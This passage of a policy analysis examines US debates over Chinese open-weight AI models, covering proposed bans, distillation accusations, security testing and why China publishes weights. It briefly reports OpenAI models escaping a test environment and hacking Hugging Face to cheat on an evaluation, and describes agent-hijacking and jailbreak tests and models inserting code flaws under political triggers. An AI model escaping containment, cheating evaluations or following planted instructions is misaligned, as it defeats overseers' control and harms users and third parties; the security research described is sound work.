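The risk to customers' data also looks smaller than the comparison suggests. In an April letter to Airbnb, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, the chairmen stressed that Chinese law obliges companies to give "technical support and assistance" to public security authorities on request. But a developer can hand over only the data it holds. Airbnb and DoorDash had not contracted with or paid any Chinese developer, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

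The argument is stronger for future versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb could keep its current copy of Qwen whatever happened, but if it lost access to later versions and had no good alternative, it would fall behind competitors that did. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees giving the weights away and then selling products and services around them as the same approach Huawei took in telecoms. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology, along with security weaknesses, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

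Composer 2 is the best evidence for the chairmen's worry about hidden origins, because Cursor's customers could not weigh the risk of a Chinese model if they did not know they were using one. The chairmen favor disclosure, and their 12 recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the federal ban would also cover government systems and allow narrow waivers. Other proposals would help defenders share information about threats, penalise the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities, and coordinate rules with allies. None of these limits would stop a business like Airbnb from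 using Qwen to answer guests. For ordinary businesses, the chairmen rely mostly on an American open-weight initiative.

One example cited by advocates of limits supports a different argument. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack was serious, but the attacker would have had the model whether or not DoorDash used it.

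### Restrictions that Washington considered in 2025

Politicians first targeted DeepSeek's app. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. The next month Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, proposed a House bill to ban DeepSeek from federal government devices. The Navy and the state of Texas had already barred their staff from using it.

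A government department can easily ban an app from the phones and computers it owns. The ban addresses a real problem, because the app sends whatever people type to servers in China. But it doesn't stop a company from downloading the weights and running them itself. In July 2026, American companies were still free to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC report quoted on Slashdot.

Trump administration officials considered going further in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes four measures they considered.

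The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply with controlled technology. A source told Axios that this would effectively cut off American access to the laboratories' models. The effect would be indirect, however, because the list governs what Americans send abroad, and a company that downloads published weights sends the developer nothing. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is already on the list, and Americans still use them. Listing a laboratory would do more to cut off its supply of American chips, and it might also lead cautious lawyers to advise clients against using its models.

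The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a public warning about Chinese laboratories. Such a warning would have no legal force, but a bank that ignored it would struggle to justify that decision after a breach.

The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can yet prove that a model with billions of parameters has no hidden weakness, so few companies could safely give that guarantee, and the order might have worked much like a ban.

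Commerce also circulated draft rules based on its powers over technology supply chains, which let it prohibit Americans' dealings in technology from foreign adversaries. It used these powers in 2024 against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Unlike the Entity List, such rules could apply directly to American users.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four measures. By June 2026 a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the administration did put Alibaba on a separate list of Chinese military companies that month. That list mainly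 affects Pentagon contracts, and Airbnb went on using Alibaba's Qwen.

### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea of a ban. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and cost far less to use than comparable American models. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and first on a test of building web interfaces, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Moonshot said that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models. The company published the weights on 27 July.

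In the days between, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the charge. Both officials targeted the alleged theft rather than open weights themselves. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* suggested that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open models. Supporters of restrictions had also gained ground inside the administration. Sriram Krishnan, one of the advisers who had resisted the 2025 measures, had left, and the new model added to fears about cyberattacks.

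According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* adds to this list a national emergency declaration, which would let the president restrict transactions involving the models.

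A ban on cloud hosting would have restricted K3 more than most models. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single chip, so most companies would have to rent access from someone with a large cluster. The ban would hardly affect a Qwen model that fits on a laptop.

After an outcry from Silicon Valley, including the industry letter of 24 July, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. A House subcommittee took the same approach in September by approving the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Lobbying may not have been the only cause, since industry officials had expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

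The government kept up some pressure. That month the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a public advisory about distillation, not the dangers of using Chinese models (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List because it suspected the firm of diverting AI chips to China (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). By then the government was doing more to restrict Chinese developers' access to what they need to train models than to restrict which models Americans may download.

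### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

The government can stop someone from using a closed model by giving an order to one company. A popular open-weight model may sit on thousands of private machines, and anyone with a copy can make another. Removing it from Hugging Face would slow new users, but they could still get it from a foreign site or a colleague.

Often there are no purchase records either. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so invoices would not have revealed their use of Chinese models. Derivatives make enforcement harder still. Lawmakers banning Qwen would have to decide whether the ban covered a model that an American company had trained further, merged with another or used only to generate training data. Anysphere's product carried an American name, and regulators might never have noticed that it was built on a Moonshot model if the company had said nothing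 and no outsider had looked closely. A bill of materials would help only if sellers honestly declared what they used.

The government could still enforce a ban against cloud providers, federal contractors and large companies. They have the most to lose from breaking the law and are generally the least likely to misuse a model. Criminals and foreign governments would keep using the models. A ban could therefore reduce the dependence that worries the House chairmen without doing much to prevent hacking.

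Such limits would also take useful tools away from defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An American open-weight model of similar ability could have done the same job, so the incident is a better argument for open weights in general than for Chinese models in particular.

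A broader scheme to license the publication of weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme from the start.

### Anthropic's position and the charge of protectionism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a different approach on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning them.

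Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether American businesses use Chinese models or whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly misaligned. Open weights can make this worse, but banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

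Amodei therefore proposes three other measures:

- **Chips.** The United States should sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and should stop smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to train better models than America's.
- **Distillation.** The government should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
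- **Testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, with exemptions for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, but not with its claim that wide access to capable models favours defenders. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine or other defence would take years to develop and deliver. The Hugging Face incident supports the letter's view for cybersecurity, but one case is not enough to settle the question there, and it is not evidence about biology. Amodei wants to settle the question through testing.

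Many in the industry suspected a commercial motive. On the Sunday after K3's announcement, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He called them a duopoly in AI model revenue, evidently meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds.

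Amodei answered that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". OpenAI, which had signed the industry letter, said open and closed models both had a role.

The lobbying reports come from unnamed officials, and they do not necessarily contradict Amodei. A company can oppose a ban on open weights and still ask for measures that would slow its Chinese competitors, such as chip controls and action against distillation. Just Security suspects that Anthropic's approach could lead to a ban on Chinese models based on unproven accusations of distillation. It argues that a company with a genuine complaint about stolen intellectual property should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can already block infringing imports.

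The commercial motive is real, but many signatories of the industry letter have one too, so each proposal is better judged by whom it would affect. A ban on use by American businesses would bring closed laboratories new customers and do little to stop attackers, so Sacks's charge fits it well. Chip controls are harder to dismiss as protectionism, because they would also slow the development of models that China's army keeps secret and that never compete for American customers.

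### Making market access depend on testing

Just Security would use Amodei's third measure to decide which models may be sold or offered in the United States. Every highly capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw a model from the market if continued testing revealed a new danger. The testers might be an industry body under government supervision, or private auditors vetted by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre.

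Chinese developers might refuse to take part, but China already requires foreign and domestic companies to submit their models for review before offering them to its public. That review enforces political censorship, so it is a precedent for screening models rather than for testing their safety. American testers would not always need a developer's help, since they can download an open-weight model, though only after its release.

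The proposal treats countries equally, but it would probably be harder on open models than on closed ones. The developer of a closed model can rely on filters and monitoring to pass the test, whereas a realistic test of an open model has to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. The stricter treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but it would also give developers of closed models an advantage.

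Withdrawing a model from the market would not erase the copies people had already downloaded. Testing could keep a dangerous model out of products that Americans buy, but it could help against an attacker only if it happened before the model was published. Testing a Chinese model before publication would require China's cooperation. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

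## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

By the summer of 2026, hardly anyone in Washington wanted to ban open weights as such, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026). McGuire wants to keep Chinese models out of American businesses but, like the defenders of openness, would leave American open-weight models on the market. The two camps still disagree largely about facts: how Chinese laboratories caught up, whether running a Chinese model on an American server makes it safe, whom powerful weights help most, and how long China will keep publishing them.

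### How far Chinese progress rests on distillation

If Chinese developers advance mainly by training on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, the United States could slow them by guarding those models and punishing the companies that copy them. Publishing strong American weights would undermine that effort, because anyone could download them. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research and on chips, measures against distillation would achieve little and export controls would matter more.

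The US government made its main public case on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the owners' terms and probably with Beijing's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Their boldest claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the amount of data taken doesn't show how much it improved the companies' models.

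The agencies' dates for DeepSeek conflict with their list of the models it distilled. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1's debut in January 2025, so they cannot have been used to train the version that alarmed investors. Part of the discrepancy arises because DeepSeek kept the same names for later versions, including a new R1 in May 2025 and V3.1 in August, which could have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out in August or September, after the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list must be wrong. At most four of the listed models, all from the GPT-4 family, came out early enough to have been used for the original R1. The list omits OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the most obvious candidate.

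None of the six companies immediately responded, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*, though in July Moonshot had already denied the charge over Kimi K3. The Chinese government replied the next day. Its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance but did not address the allegations company by company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

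In July China's Ministry of Commerce had also argued that American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). At least one, the start-up Thinking Machines, has done so, using Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model (Fortune, 2026). But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so this is hardly the same as collecting answers from a closed service that forbids it.

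Anthropic has given the most detailed public figures. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the other two would have collected roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 learned from about 20 billion tokens of comparable example answers, so the larger campaigns could have made a real difference.

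How much a rival model's answers help depends on where in training a developer uses them. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer usually trains it to imitate good answers, which a rival's model can supply. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, argues that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning contributes more to the final result. Lambert also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have shaped Kimi K3, but the agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is good evidence that Claude's answers got into the training data, but little evidence of how much they improved the model.

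Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, tries to estimate the benefit of distillation in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Among other cases, it looked at the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If distillation tripled the value of each chip-hour, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would still have less than a third of its rival's effective computing power.

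Chips therefore look like the tighter constraint, and Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have a far greater effect than limits on distillation. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, predicts that losing access to American models would set some Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, which would make distillation only part of the explanation.

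The public evidence supports the charge that large-scale distillation happened, but not the claim that it is the core of Chinese development. A controlled experiment could settle the matter by training the same model with and without the disputed answers and comparing the results. Only the Chinese developers have the actual data, but an American laboratory could closely imitate the experiment using its own records of what they requested. American companies would provide a rougher test if they managed to stop Chinese developers from collecting answers. If Chinese models then fell further behind while their supply of chips stayed the same, the agencies were closer to the truth than Lambert.

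### What an American server does and does not fix

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts that running a Chinese model on American hardware keeps data out of China, but argues that this is not enough because the model keeps whatever behaviors it learned in training. If those behaviors are harmless or easy to correct, the government only needs to restrict Chinese apps and Chinese-hosted services. If they are dangerous and hard to find, it makes sense to restrict what Chinese models may do, wherever they run.

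The best-known tests come from CAISI, which compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic in autumn 2025. One part tested for agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). GovConExec reported that the DeepSeek agents often sent phishing emails or passed on login credentials in the simulations.

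The ratio is alarming, but a buyer also needs the underlying rates. Twelve times as many failures could mean 12 in a thousand attacks instead of one, or 600 instead of 50. A company can also limit the damage by requiring approval before an agent sends email or opens password files, which is sensible with any model.

CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests made this way, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters much more to a business that runs a public chatbot than to one that uses a model to summarise its own files. On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American ones.

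Later models have not all followed the same pattern. CAISI's 2026 assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, though it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did (CAISI). Chinese models are therefore not inevitably insecure, and a rule based only on nationality would treat GLM-5.2 and the older DeepSeek models alike. Political bias seems more persistent. CNAS reviewed seven leading Chinese developers in June 2026 and found that ideological alignment with the Communist Party was deepening with every new model. This bias matters more in a search engine or a history tutor, which will be asked about subjects like Tiananmen Square, than in a hotel's booking assistant, which may never be.

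The most worrying finding comes from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. It gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks and found that severe security flaws in the code were more likely when the prompt mentioned topics the Communist Party considers sensitive. The likelihood rose by as much as half, which would take a rate of 20%, for example, to 30%. McGuire cites evidence that Chinese models are also more likely to insert vulnerabilities when the user appears to be an American government employee.

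Neither finding shows that anyone planted the flaws. Training a model to avoid certain subjects might accidentally disturb its other behaviour and produce the same flawed code. The cause matters less to a buyer than whether the flaw can be found and removed. McGuire argues that nobody could confirm a repair, since it is virtually impossible to tell from the weights how a model will behave. That is also true of American models, although China's government has more reason to want flaws in American software. Security scans and human review catch some bad code regardless of who wrote it, but they offer only weak protection for a power grid.

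Cloud providers have done little to fill the gap in testing. Microsoft said it had tested R1 before offering it, but it now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Customers are responsible for the testing, and many lack the staff to do it. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would fund a robust testing programme at CAISI.

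Researchers could usefully repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on several Chinese and American models, changing only the political detail in each task and publishing the full error rates. They could also run the same tasks on R1-1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of R1. If the extra flaws disappeared in that version, retraining would look like a workable remedy for known problems. That result would not rule out a flaw that appears only under conditions nobody has thought to test.

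### Whether capable weights help attackers more than defenders

In cybersecurity, a model that can find software flaws helps both attackers who want to exploit them and defenders who want to fix them. If attackers gain more from open weights than defenders do, governments have a reason to require tests, and perhaps delays, before developers publish the strongest models. But delays would harm the people they are meant to protect if defenders gain more.

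Much depends on how long defenders have the best tools to themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, as Hedlin reports. CAISI's results fit that range. It found that GLM-5.2, which was out by June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In an earlier assessment of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the United States led China by roughly eight months overall. The gap may therefore be narrower in hacking than in general ability.

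A lag in months can hide large differences in what models can do. When the British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July on a simulated attack against a company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of exploits, the American models achieved full control in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither Chinese model did so in any, The Decoder reported. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 its initial access, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks (CAISI).

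Some observers found these results reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an account of Zhipu's next model, takes them as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

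Zhipu recognised the danger and held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls and brought in vetted security partners. Two weeks may be enough to examine a model, but it is not long for a hospital or water company to learn of a flaw, test the fix and install it on old equipment.

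Incidents so far support both sides. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks reportedly used a DeepSeek model, which confirms that criminals use open weights, but not that the attacks would have failed without them. On the defending side, Hugging Face successfully used GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, in its investigation after closed models refused to help. Open weights would give defenders less of an advantage if closed developers gave verified security teams access with fewer restrictions. Attackers would still benefit from open weights, because they can download them without proving who they are.

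Developers can also try to make the weights less dangerous. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A model that is good at programming in general can apparently work out much of what the filter removed. This is a reason not to rely on filtered data alone, at least for cyber skills.

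The evidence so far supports testing the strongest models before release more than it supports any general claim about whether attackers or defenders benefit more. To settle that question, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether a closed or older model would have worked as well, and what tools the victim had. It would also help to know how quickly organisations repair the flaws that the best closed models find. If most take longer than the four to seven months open models need to catch up, the closed models' lead is not protecting them.

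### Why China publishes weights, and whether it will continue

The House committee chairmen describe Chinese openness as a strategy to make other countries dependent. If they are right, American companies should expect prices to rise and terms to tighten once switching becomes difficult, and Washington would have grounds to treat the subsidies behind the models as a trade problem. If the laboratories publish weights for their own commercial reasons, punishing Beijing would be misdirected. American users would still have no guarantee of the next version, since a company can change its business model at any time.

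The Chinese state clearly encourages openness. Its 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, made open source part of national digital strategy, and President Xi Jinping publicly called for open-source development at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026. According to the House committee, the State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". It says state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses.

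Chinese planners also want to reduce China's own dependence. Jin and colleagues find three aims in the policy documents: a larger domestic ecosystem, common technical standards and resilience against foreign pressure. They also tracked forks, the copies programmers make of a software project to modify it. Around major American policy events such as new chip controls, language-model projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. This does not prove that the controls caused the increase, since Chinese AI was growing quickly anyway, but it fits the idea that American restrictions have made openness more attractive in China.

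The laboratories have their own reasons to publish weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing K3 lets Moonshot spread the model far beyond its own computers and compete with American companies that keep their weights private. This is especially useful to a company short of chips, because others can run the model on their own machines. Imitation also mattered. Baidu, a Chinese search company that had defended closed models, cited DeepSeek's example when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, according to Epoch. Moonshot is still a commercial company. It raised $2 billion in May 2026, reported more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue, and charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable.

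In the quotations about "binding" users, researchers at a Chinese state institution describe the approach in terms close to the chairmen's. The quotations do not show that Beijing directs each release, because state support and commercial ambition are compatible.

Some developers are already giving away less. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This could affect many medium-sized hosting firms, whereas Meta's threshold for Llama, 700 million monthly users, affected only the largest technology companies. Moonshot's requirement would not apply to a manufacturer that used K3 only inside its own business. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship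 AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), but this is weaker evidence of a change because Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller Qwen models.

Beijing's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they exempt technology that is already public and promise simplified licensing for open-source exports. These terms suggest that Beijing does not want to stop the release of model weights. But officials could still refuse a licence, so the draft would give Beijing a way to hold back a particular model, which it lacks while developers can publish as they please.

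The proposal did not immediately stop leading open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Chinese officials will show their intentions more clearly in the final list of controlled technologies and in how they handle the first application to publish a model they consider militarily useful.
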